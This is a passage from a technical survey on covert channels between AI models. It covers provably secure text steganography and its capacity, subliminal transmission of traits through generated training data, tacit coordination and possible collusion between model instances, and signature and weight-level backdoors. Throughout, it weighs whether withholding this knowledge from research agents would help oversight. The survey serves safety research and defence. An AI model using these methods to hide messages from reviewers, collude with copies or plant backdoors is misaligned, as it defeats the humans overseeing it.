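Qi and colleagues write that Alice and Bob must share the language model, its tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), the pseudorandom generator, the keys and the text that precedes the message. In Yan and Murawaki's scheme, they must also agree on the length of the message. Two copies of one model already share the weights and the tokeniser, but they still need a shared key. One copy could leave a key in a file for the other, but a reviewer might find it. The copies could also try to choose the same key without communicating, but an overseer with access to the same model might then arrive at it too.

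Alice also has to control how the tokens are drawn. The software that runs a chat model draws the random numbers, so an agent that only answers prompts cannot apply these schemes to its own replies. It could still pick words by a private code, like the prisoner who used first letters, but no proof covers such improvised methods. An agent that runs another model to produce training data controls that model's sampling. Most schemes also require the full list of token probabilities, which companies often withhold from outside users. Pang and Bai's 2025 scheme works without the list, as long as the sender and receiver can set the seed for each token.

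As with a network's initial weights, a company can therefore choose the seed for a data-generation run, then rerun the model and check that the text matches. The check only works if the software gives exactly the same result each time, and the software that runs large models does not always do so.

### What breaks the channel

Alice sends text, and Bob has to split it back into tokens. Qi and colleagues give the example of a sender who generates "any" and "thing" as separate tokens, which the receiver's tokeniser may turn into the single token "anything". Bob then assigns the wrong bits to that word and continues from a different sequence of tokens, so all the later predictions can differ from Alice's. An error-correcting code can repair a few wrong bits, but Qi and colleagues note that simply adding one does not work here.

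Earlier fixes removed ambiguous tokens from the candidates, which changed the probabilities and invalidated the security proof. Qi and colleagues instead group tokens that begin with the same characters. The hidden message selects a group, and the shared generator then selects a token within it, so Bob can reproduce that choice. Every token keeps its original probability, and the method eliminated decoding errors in their experiments. The method loses some capacity because the choice within a group encodes none of the message.

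Rewording should do at least as much damage as a wrong split. If an editor or another model replaces a word early in a report, Bob predicts everything after it from the wrong context. Resampling, which means discarding the text and generating a new one with fresh random numbers, removes the message completely. Routine processing could have a similar effect on code. For example, a formatting tool that changes the spacing also changes the tokens.

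The calculations must match as well. Yan and Murawaki used high-precision arithmetic because rounding errors could otherwise lead to a wrong message.

### Entropy limits capacity

If a scheme leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the average number of bits it can send per token is at most the entropy of the model's prediction:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. For the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits, so 200 such tokens can carry 350 bits. For a choice between 0.97 and 0.03, the entropy is about 0.19 bits, and 200 tokens can carry only about 39. If the model always outputs its most likely token, the entropy is zero and there is no room for a message at all. Alice can always send more by distorting the probabilities, but she then gives up the guarantee.

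Measured entropy varies a lot between models. Yan and Murawaki found about 5.9 bits per token for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, measured about 0.6 to 1.7 bits for Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2, because chat models tend to concentrate probability on far fewer next words. At Llama 3's rate, a 200-token answer can carry about 130 bits, enough for an encryption key but only about 16 characters of plain text.

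The same figures apply to the language-model backdoor of Kalavasis and colleagues, which assumes that someone can hide a trigger in an ordinary-looking prompt. Hiding a 512-bit signature would take about 320 tokens at the rate list decoding reached with Qwen2 and about 760 at its rate with Llama 3, which is long for a prompt but not unusual.

None of these comparisons gives a separate figure for source code. Much of a program is predictable, because the language's syntax and the names already in use often leave only one sensible continuation. Comments, new names and the order of functions leave more freedom. The figure of 0.19 bits per token is therefore only an illustration, but even at that rate, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens of code could hide about 19,000 bits, or roughly 400 words of plain English.

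### How close the schemes come to the limit

Discop, a scheme from 2023, shows why it is hard to hide messages in predictable text. Alice and Bob use their key to derive a random point on the line of tokens. To send a 0, Alice picks the token at that point. To send a 1, she first moves half the length of the line, wrapping round at the end. Bob can read the bit from her choice only if the two points fall on different tokens. When there are two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, this happens 6% of the time, so the scheme sends about 0.06 bits per token, although 0.19 are possible.

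List decoding, which Pang and Bai proposed in 2026, uses nearly all of the entropy. Alice and Bob start with a list of about a million possible beginnings of the message. For each entry, they draw a token from the model's distribution using random numbers computed from the key. Alice outputs the token for the true beginning, and Bob crosses out all entries with a different token. Whenever half the list or less remains, both replace each surviving entry with two copies, one extended by a 0 and the other by a 1. At the end, Alice adds 20 check bits, also computed from the key, which almost certainly match only the true message. Eve sees nothing unusual because each token is one draw from the model's distribution.

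The next table shows the share of the available entropy that each scheme used. The last two rows come from Pang and Bai's 2025 tests and the others from their 2026 tests, which used different prompts.

| Scheme | Year | Mistral | Qwen2 | Bits recovered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meteor | 2021 | 63% | 59% | 100% |
| Discop | 2023 | 40% | 44% | 100% |
| Discop with reordered tokens | 2023 | 80% | 85% | 100% |
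| Group | 2025 | 59% | 62% | 100% |
| Shimmer | 2025 | 78% | 84% | 100% |
| SparSamp | 2025 | 87% | 91% | 100% |
| List decoding | 2026 | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| iMEC | 2023 | 69% | 75% | 88% (Mistral), 99.5% (Qwen2) |
| Adaptive dynamic sampling | 2025 | 91% | 91% | 100% |

Yan and Murawaki's range-coding scheme used 99.98% of the entropy on GPT-2, where SparSamp used 97%. The latest schemes have almost reached the limit, so future ones can gain little except by finding text with more entropy. On Mistral, though, SparSamp sent slightly more bits per token than list decoding, 0.81 against 0.79. Pang and Bai put the chance that list decoding fails at less than one in a million and saw no errors in 1,000 samples. A real receiver would match this only if it first recovered exactly the tokens that the sender generated.

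Qi and colleagues count Meteor among the schemes that leave the probabilities unchanged, but Yan and Murawaki measured a relative entropy of 0.042 bits per token. Over 200 tokens that adds up to more than 8 bits, and the bound on Eve's advantage then no longer excludes any value. Yan and Murawaki measured zero relative entropy for iMEC, Discop and SparSamp, and proved that it is zero for their own scheme.

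Pang and Bai also trained a classifier to tell stegotext from ordinary output. In the 2026 tests, its F1 score was between 50% and 55% for every scheme, on a measure of accuracy where guessing gives about 50%. Three people who judged 500 texts per model for Yan and Murawaki were right between 47% and 51% of the time. These tests help catch mistakes in the software but add little to the proofs. The classifier was trained on only about 1,200 texts at a time and did hardly better against Meteor than against schemes with no measured distortion.

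### Traits that pass without a message

Data generated by one model can influence another even if nobody has encoded a message in it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that mentioned the trait and fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Code and written-out mathematical reasoning could also pass on traits. Number lists even transmitted broad misalignment from a teacher fine-tuned to behave badly, after Cloud and colleagues had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

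Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary prose. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words connected with the animal. They then fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with a student trained on paraphrases from a teacher model that had not been told it loved the animal.

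The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points and the preference for eagles by 11.1. Elephants and wolves gained only 2 to 3 points, and the result for owls was not statistically significant. The effect was about as strong when the sentences insulted the animal. A teacher model that preferred dolphins still raised the student's preference for them by 18.1 points when it paraphrased sentences such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies". The study covered one small model and harmless preferences, and no person checked the paraphrases systematically, so subtle changes of meaning may have survived. Still, the results suggest that a company cannot rely on reading the data to catch such a transfer, and that rewording the data would not help if the model with the trait did it.

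### How a list of numbers can carry a preference

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the effect to a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity in one direction. An instruction to love cats has roughly the same effect on the teacher as adding such a vector. The shift makes the teacher talk about cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A filter can remove the talk of cats, but the changes in the numbers remain. A student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers acquires a similar vector and, through it, the fondness for cats.

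Blank and colleagues tested the vector's role in both the teacher and the student. When they kept the instruction but cancelled the vector inside the teacher, the numbers transmitted almost none of the trait. The students acquired the trait when the teacher was given the vector without the instruction. Resetting the student's activity along its learned direction removed more than half of the effect, so the vector explains much of the transfer but not all.

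This also explains why teacher and student normally have to come from the same original model. Another model represents cats by a different direction, which has different side effects on the numbers it generates. For four of 16 animals, the vector could not change the model's stated preference, and the preference for those animals did not transfer at all.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a particular way of fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's large tables of weights unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables to each. The rank is the width of the thin tables. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, an adapter of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. The preference for cats was passed on most strongly at rank 8, and the preferences for eagles, owls and wolves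 at rank 64. The effect weakened at much lower or higher ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights.

The system prompt, or standing instruction, mattered just as much. Nief and colleagues trained student models to imitate a teacher model that favored wolves, under a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. At rank 8, these students named wolves in 97.9% of answers with the same prompt, but in 0.9% when the prompt called the model Qwen.

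"Artifact" may be too strong a word. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences under full fine-tuning in three models, but students sometimes still learned a weaker form of the steering vector. They note that Cloud and colleagues saw subliminal learning in small, simple networks without these restrictions. The most consistent results for language models come from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its method. The two 2026 papers also disagree about Llama 3.1, in which Blank and colleagues observed the effect and Nief and colleagues did not. Full fine-tuning therefore gives a company some reassurance, but doesn't guarantee that its models won't pick up hidden traits.

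### Finding the responsible data

If the content of the data reveals nothing suspicious, a company could examine how the data influences the model. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour, usually from the direction in which the example changes the weights. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried three such methods on three models, with three animals per model.

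The best method, EK-FAC, gave mixed results. When Weckbecker and colleagues used it to rank individual tokens, students trained on the top tenth acquired more of the preference than those trained on the bottom tenth in all nine cases. The difference ranged from a quarter of the full effect to slightly more than the full effect. When they ranked whole examples, they found no reliable difference in three of the nine cases. They could not explain why the method worked for some animals and models but not for others.

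Looking for divergence tokens worked better. These are the points where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens, so finding them requires several such teachers to compare. Attribution also starts from examples of the unwanted behaviour, so a company has to know what it is looking for, as does a defender against poisoned labels.

A different method examines the trained student. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, translated the weight changes into the words they made more likely. This identified nearly every student's trait without access to the training data. However, the students were LoRA models with a single planted trait, and a company's ordinary training changes far more about a model.

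### Intent, control and knowledge

Steganography requires a sender who intends to send a message. In subliminal learning, the teacher model only has to have a trait and produce data, and it may not be capable of planning. A company could therefore pass a flaw from one generation of models to the next even if none of the models was trying to deceive the company.

A steganographer can send any message that fits, but a sender using subliminal learning has little control over what the student learns. Amjith and colleagues told teacher models either to love or to hate cats, then trained student models on numbers the teachers generated. Students of the cat-hating teachers named the cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of the cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude made more difference for owls and the colour crimson. Nobody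 has shown that subliminal learning can transmit something as specific as a date, a key or a plan. Subliminal learning also requires training the student on thousands of examples, whereas Bob only has to read a text.

Provably secure schemes and subliminal learning differ most in the knowledge they require. To use a provably secure scheme, an agent must either understand encryption and sampling or find a finished program, and several of the research groups have published theirs. Subliminal learning requires no knowledge, so removing documents about it from an agent's training data would not stop it from happening by accident. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each dataset and testing that model for unwanted traits. Using a teacher from a different model family should also help, although they cite mixed evidence on whether traits can cross between families.

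Knowledge would matter to an agent that wanted to exploit the effect. Blank and colleagues mention a method that trains a steering vector to strengthen the transfer. An agent that knew of this method and could alter a teacher's internal activity might be able to choose a trait and pass it on more reliably than it could with an instruction.

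## Coordination between model instances without communication

Unlike hidden messages and inherited traits, tacit coordination doesn't require text to pass from one model to another, but it helps two agents only when each can predict what the other will choose. If one agent needs a fact that only the other has, they need a channel. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave each of two agents half of an arithmetic problem and told neither that the other existed. When the agents shared a storage area, both found the answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in another, compared with none in either version when each had its own.

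### Why equilibrium theory gives no answer

Suppose two people each name a whole number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if their numbers match. Game theorists usually analyse such games by looking for Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no player could do better by changing only their own. Both players naming 37 is an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would lose the prize. The same is true of every other number, and the prize is always the same, so the theory gives the players no reason to choose any particular one. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) proves that if players in identical positions ignore what the options are called, they can only choose at random. In this game they would win 1% of the time.

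Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people do much better than this because they pay attention to the labels. In the number game, people often choose 1, 50 or 100. When two players win by calling the same side of a coin, most call heads, perhaps because people usually say "heads or tails" in that order.

Labels are much less useful to players who have to choose differently. If two players win only by calling opposite sides of a coin, any reason one of them has for calling heads is also a reason for the other. Unless something distinguishes them, such as an agreed order, they can do no better than choose at random and win half the time. Random choice works well when there are more options. Two players who each pick one of 100 numbers at random will differ 99% of the time.

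### How people find a focal point

A person who wants to give the same answer as a stranger could give the first one that comes to mind and hope the stranger thinks of it too. Economists call this primary salience. Under secondary salience, the person instead gives the answer they expect to come to the stranger's mind. For example, someone whose favourite flower is the lily may still say "rose". Schelling salience requires only a rule that singles out one option, even if hardly anyone would choose that option spontaneously. Few people asked for a number would say 1, but the rule "pick the smallest positive whole number" singles it out.

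Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (*The Nature of Salience*, 1994) separated primary salience, where an answer simply comes to mind first, from deliberate coordination. They asked some people for any answer and others for one that would match a partner's. Ballestero and colleagues, who later adapted the design, report that people match more often when they are trying to, so primary salience cannot fully explain the matches.

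Two theories try to explain how people coordinate without communicating. Cognitive hierarchy theory assumes that people reason to different depths. Someone at level 0 picks whatever appeals to them, someone at level 1 chooses the best reply to level 0, and people at higher levels reply to those below them, so every level's choice depends on what people would pick without thinking. Team reasoning, which Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed, assumes that each player asks "What should we do?" rather than how to reply to the other. Each player looks for the rule that would work best if both followed it, and then follows it.

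The theories can lead to different choices. Suppose two people each choose one of three boxes and are paid only if they choose the same one. Two identical boxes pay each person £10, and a third, of a different colour, pays each person £9. A player who expects the other to choose at random will choose a £10 box. But if both do that, they can't agree on which one, so they match half the time and get £5 each on average. Team reasoners take this into account and choose the £9 box.

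Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, tested how people play games with this structure. People were more likely to use team reasoning if the distinctive option also divided the money more equally, and less likely if the other options paid both players more, as in the example. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, point out that much of the evidence for team reasoning also fits a simpler account, in which each player assumes that the other chooses at random and makes the best reply to that random choice. For instance, if one option pays slightly more than the rest, both theories predict that players will choose it.

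### Measuring agreement

Researchers compare groups of players with the coordination index, which is the probability that two randomly chosen members of a group made the same choice. If n players choose and mⱼ of them pick option j, the index is

C = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Suppose ten players choose among five options, and six pick A, three pick B and one picks C. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw two players in order. Both players chose A in 6 × 5 = 30 of these draws and B in 3 × 2 = 6. The index is therefore 36/90 = 0.4, while random choice would give 0.2 on average. Multiplying the index by the number of options gives the normalised index, which is 2 here. A normalised index of 1 means that the players did no better than chance.

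*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) tested the two theories with multiple-choice questions in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some participants picked any option, some guessed what another participant would choose, and some tried to coordinate with a partner. Cognitive hierarchy theory implies that guessing and coordinating should produce similar answers, because both depend on predicting what appeals to someone else. In Nottingham the normalised index was 1.20 for picking, 1.98 for guessing and 2.18 for coordinating, which fits that theory. In Amsterdam it was 1.12, 1.27 and 1.85. The large gain from guessing to coordinating suggests that people there looked for a rule instead of predicting each other's tastes. The paper concluded that the Amsterdam experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the Nottingham experiment supported cognitive hierarchy theory, so people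 probably use both.

The index measures agreement between pairs, and agreement is less likely in larger groups. Suppose each instance of a model independently picks one option with probability 0.8 and two others with probability 0.1 each. Two instances agree with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. Five instances all agree with probability 0.8⁵ + 2 × 0.1⁵, or about 33%, and ten with probability of about 11%. A plan for five instances is much more likely to work if it can tolerate one instance choosing differently, because at least four of the five pick the popular option about 74% of the time.

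### Language models on the same questions

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 models. They asked each model every question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. The table shows the average normalised index for people, three versions of Llama and two versions of Qwen, with the answers merged within each model family.

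| Experiment and task | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models' biggest lead over people was in picking, where nobody had asked them to agree. People improved much more than the models when trying to match, almost catching up with Qwen in Amsterdam and passing it in Nottingham. When Aharon and colleagues pooled the answers of seven models from three families, people were clearly ahead in Nottingham on both guessing and coordinating. Models from a single family agreed substantially more, because related models give less varied answers. Aharon and colleagues write that people stayed ahead in Nottingham even then, but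 their figures for Llama contradict this.

The models did worst on questions where people relied on shared culture. Asked to choose among Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, people trying to match a partner's answer overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models mostly split between two options. Among five prizes, people chose money and models most often chose chocolate. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many people chose 2000, but models frequently chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. That rule singles out one option, but it only works if the partner also thinks of primes.

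A hint in the prompt could help a lot. When the prompt told the model that it was in Nottingham and paired with somebody from there, nearly all answers to the question about times became Saturday night, and the normalised index reached 4.74 out of 5. On a question about four US states and the Canadian province of Ontario, people had favoured Florida, but a prompt that recommended choosing something different from the rest moved almost all the models' answers to Ontario. The models therefore had the relevant knowledge but often did not use it unless the prompt suggested a rule.

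Aharon and colleagues ran two open models from OpenAI, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More reasoning did not clearly improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list, which was useless because the order was random. With the Nottingham prompt and high effort, it often chose 1978 because the local football club won the league that year. A partner would have to make the same association to match it.

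Aharon and colleagues also tried a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Two players separately decide which of them should get each disc on a board. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. GPT-oss-120B, matched with recorded human play, had a combined score of about 61, compared with 51 for pairs of people and 66 when one side always assigned each disc to the nearer player. The larger model did better than the smaller one, but more reasoning again made no difference.

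### Similarity by default and by strategy

Two instances may agree often because they are the same model and give the same answer to almost any question, or because they adjust their answers to match. Ballestero and colleagues call these primary and strategic algorithmic monoculture. To distinguish the two, they asked 16 models and 301 people 12 open-ended questions, such as "name a city". One version asked for any valid answer, another rewarded matching a partner, and a third rewarded differing from one. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

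| Pair | Any answer | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two instances of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

The reward for matching raised agreement by 14 to 17 percentage points in every row, so most of the models' advantage over people existed without it. Different models agreed more than twice as often as people even without a reward, probably because developers train them on similar data. Instances that shared weights agreed 21 points more often than different models did.

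The prompts that offered a reward also told the model to think thoroughly, and the plain version did not. Ballestero and colleagues' statement that only the incentives differed between the versions is therefore not quite true for the models. The extra instruction could explain some of the change from 58% to 72%, but not the gap between 72% and 27%, because both of those prompts contained it.

The models' answers also changed in ways that suggest strategy. The models chose the number 1 in 5.8% of answers when any number would do, but in 78.8% when their answers had to match. The letter E, the most common in English, rose from fifth place to half of all answers. Both are the kind of option that Schelling salience predicts.

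Individual models varied widely. Gemma 3 27B agreed with itself 92% of the time when giving any answer, 92% when trying to match and 93% when trying to differ, so its agreement came almost entirely from its default answers. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with itself less when trying to match (79%) than when it was not (89%). DeepSeek-70B's self-agreement rose from 37% to 74% when it was rewarded for matching and fell to 21% when it was rewarded for differing.

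The models could have given different answers more often than they did. When Ballestero and colleagues had them list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, two instances agreed only 12% of the time. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and sampling at the lowest temperature raised agreement on all three tasks. In the extreme case, two instances that always choose their most likely answer will agree every time if they have the same prompt, even if neither has any information about the other.

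Research agents seldom have the same prompt, because they work on different tasks with different files and conversations in context. When Ballestero and colleagues told the models that they were acting for people of various ages, occupations and backgrounds, the models behaved more like the human participants, although they still had more difficulty differing from one another. The 72% figure is therefore probably too high for two agents in the middle of separate jobs.

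### Reasoning about a copy

An instance that knows it is facing a copy of itself has an additional reason to expect that they will make the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Douglas Hofstadter argued that a player who knows that the other reasons in exactly the same way should cooperate, because they will make the same choice. He called this superrationality. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Causal decision theory recommends defecting because one player's choice does not cause the other's, while evidential decision theory recommends cooperating because each player's choice is evidence of what the other will do.

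Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine models on this game, with and without a score for how similar the other player was. Without a score, eight defected practically every time. At 100% similarity, six cooperated every time. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and never above that. Each figure comes from only ten answers, but the differences between models are large. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were pure noise, so a model may act on a baseless belief in similarity. Kundu and colleagues add that exact copies are rare in practice, because two agents would need the same weights, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions.

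Telling two copies of a model that they are copies has made little difference when they only have to match. In experiments by Ballestero and colleagues, this information raised agreement by 1.7 percentage points on the matching task and lowered it by 2.0 points on the differing task, and neither change was statistically significant. The models' written reasoning changed far more than their choices.

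In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that every other player in a game was the same model. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly did much better than the equilibrium benchmark, and often came close to the best joint result. Several smaller open models did well when the players had to make the same choice, but came near the worst possible result when they had to make different ones. In groups of four to six players with three options each, almost all the open models scored at or below the benchmark in most games. The researchers did not test the two stronger models in groups because of the cost, so this result may not apply to them.

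Telling a model that its partner is a copy of itself can even make coordination worse. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess wins both players 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can turn on a light without losing points, but the players have not agreed what it means. She can also give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. As Alice, GPT-5.2 chose this safe option about 75% of the time. When the prompt said that Bob was an identical instance, it did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light whichever animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. Gemini 3 Pro, the exception among the models tested, consistently treated "on" as "cat", so it coordinated well with itself but not with other models.

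More capable models do not reliably do better at this game. Higher reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2. A game can also have more than one focal point. In another game by Hayler and colleagues, one lever paid slightly more than the others and another was marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payment, and other models switched between the two.

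### What removing texts on game theory could affect

Default agreement comes from everything a model has learned about which city, number or file name to produce first. It does not depend on texts about game theory or any other particular set of documents. A company could reduce this agreement by using different models for different jobs or by sampling more randomly.

Removing such texts from training data could affect agreement that depends on reasoning about a counterpart. A model that had never read about focal points might be less likely to look for one, and a model that had never read about superrationality might not treat a copy's likely choice as a reason to cooperate. None of these experiments compared a model with a counterpart trained without such texts, so the size of the effect is unknown. It is probably small for focal points. Ballestero and colleagues recruited people online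 who typically spent about four minutes on all 12 questions, yet a reward for matching more than doubled their agreement. People reason in the same way when they look for a friend in a crowd, and ordinary stories and conversations contain many examples. Superrationality is a more specialised idea, so removing it might make more difference, but a capable model could also work it out from a description of the game.

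### From neutral games to harmful collusion

In all these games the experimenters told the models what counted as success, and usually that they had a partner. Two misaligned agents would each have to already have the same harmful goal, and skill at matching is little evidence of that. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Their coordination scores were similar, between 0.62 and 0.85, but their rates of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Models also don't necessarily identify with their copies. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), unmodified models judged an identical deployment to be themselves in fewer than 1% of responses.

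To carry out a harmful plan, agents might also have to agree on a target, a method and a time without discussing any of them, rather than just name the same city. If they had an independent 66% chance of agreeing on each, they would agree on all three only 29% of the time. The plan would also have to work, and the most conspicuous option may be a poor one. Many plans require the agents to take different roles, and several of the models were much worse at this than at matching. An agent loses a few points at most for a mistake in these games, but an agent that acted alone on a harmful plan could expose itself. An overseer can also ask the same model which option stands out, and guard that one first.

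These obstacles matter less when one instance reviews another's work. The reviewer only has to let a problem pass, so the two don't need to agree on a target or time. Whether they collude depends mainly on whether the reviewer is inclined to, which neutral games do not measure. The reviewer may also miss the problem unintentionally, because it is prone to the same mistakes as the author. Ballestero and colleagues cite evidence that even different models often give the same wrong answer. A company that uses one model to check another therefore has a reason to choose a different one, whether or not it suspects collusion.

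## What each technique requires a model to know or work out

Withholding knowledge from a research agent can only hinder techniques that depend on that knowledge. An agent can poison training data without having read about poisoning. But to hide a backdoor in a network's random initial weights, it has to know a published construction or invent one. The table lists what an agent needs for each technique, apart from a motive.

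| Technique | Specialised published results | General background | Access or shared secrets | Practical skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature-based backdoor | The idea of attaching a signature check to a model | Digital signatures, proofs by reduction | Control of the delivered model or its code; a private signing key | Fitting a signature into the input and the check into the model |
| Weight-level backdoor | A construction for the type of network in question | Lattice problems, high-dimensional probability, random features | Control of the random coins or the final weights; a secret direction or list | Drawing numbers that hide a pattern; testing the result |
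| Ordinary poisoning | None | How models learn from examples | Write access to training data | Writing examples that get past filters |
| Provably secure steganography | A coding scheme, or a program that implements one | Encryption, entropy, data compression, sampling from a language model | A shared key, model and preceding text; control of sampling | Making both sides' tokens and arithmetic match exactly |
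| Subliminal transmission | None if accidental; knowledge of the effect if deliberate | Fine-tuning | A teacher and a student from the same original model | Generating data and training on it |
| Focal-point coordination | None, though game theory may help | Everyday knowledge of what stands out | No channel or secret, but a common goal and similar options | Predicting what a counterpart will choose |

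The signature-based backdoor requires the agent to know one specialised idea, that a model can contain a check anyone can read but only the key holder can pass. Free software libraries include signature schemes, so the agent would not have to write any cryptography. Most of the work is fitting a signature into the input and keeping the slow check from attracting attention.

Weight-level backdoors require far more knowledge. For example, Bogdanov and colleagues draw on research into number balancing, the problem of giving each number in a list a plus or minus sign so that the total comes as close as possible to zero. An agent could follow their method without understanding the proof, but it could no longer rely on the proof's guarantee if it adapted the method to another kind of network.

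For poisoning, access to the training data matters more than having read the research. Knowing that 250 documents were enough in one experiment might save an agent some effort, but it could also just write more. An agent can use steganography without specialist knowledge if it has one of the published programs and runs it correctly. It also needs a shared key and control of the sampling, which are harder to obtain than the program.

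Accidental subliminal transmission requires no knowledge, and copies of one model can often agree on a simple choice without knowing any theory of focal points.

### What a list of papers would miss

Few papers prove that a backdoor is undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues cite 16 works, from 2017 to 2026, on backdoors that produce adversarial examples. They discuss the most closely related ones and describe the rest as empirical, saying they know of no proof that those backdoors are undetectable. The recent literature on provably secure steganography is larger, but a specialist could probably list the main schemes in an afternoon.

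The ideas are harder to keep from an agent than the papers are. Goldwasser and colleagues state the central idea, that a malicious trainer can backdoor any model using a digital signature scheme, in one sentence of their introduction. Magazine articles, lecture slides and the related-work sections of other papers contain similar sentences. One of these may be enough for an agent that already knows what a digital signature is. A one-sentence summary of a weight-level backdoor reveals less, because the agent still needs to know which distribution to draw the weights from.

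Nearly everything in the table's third column is standard course material. A first course in cryptography covers signatures, pseudorandom generators and proofs by reduction. Random features have been a common machine-learning method since 2007, and Johnson and Lindenstrauss published the theorem behind random compression in 1984. Range coding is a data compression method. Lattice problems and sparse PCA are usually taught in graduate courses, but they also have large literatures unrelated to backdoors.

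So the specialised column amounts to one idea for signature backdoors, a handful of papers for weight-level backdoors and a few dozen at most for steganography. A company could remove that material and keep the textbooks. If it also removed the textbooks, its agents would lose knowledge that many people need for ordinary work.

### Legitimate uses of the same knowledge

Security agents need to understand signatures to review software updates, encrypted connections and payment systems. Knowledge of lattices is also increasingly in demand. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that in December 2026 the US government and a group of companies including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography (encryption and signatures designed to withstand quantum computers). Much of this cryptography relies on lattice problems. Bogdanov and colleagues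 point out that the problems hidden in their backdoored networks are also hard because lattice problems are hard. An agent that helps a company replace its old cryptography therefore needs much of the background for a weight-level backdoor.

The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects AI to find algorithms that break some cryptographic systems now in use. That prospect may make it more urgent for companies to have security agents that know more cryptography.

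Watermarking has much in common with steganography. A watermark is a pattern in generated text that lets anyone with a key recognise the text as a particular model's output. Filan (2023) interviewed Aaronson about his work on watermarks for language models, which he began during a year at OpenAI. One way to make a watermark is to replace the random numbers that choose each token with numbers computed from a key, as several steganographic schemes also do. A watermark only has to show whether the text came from the model, while a hidden message can contain any information that fits.

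Signature checks and secret lists can also prove who owns a model, and Bogdanov and colleagues expect that an owner could do this repeatedly with reasonable resources. Privacy engineers use measures of the distance between distributions to limit what a published statistic reveals about any one person. People use the same kind of mathematics to measure how well a backdoor or a hidden message blends in.

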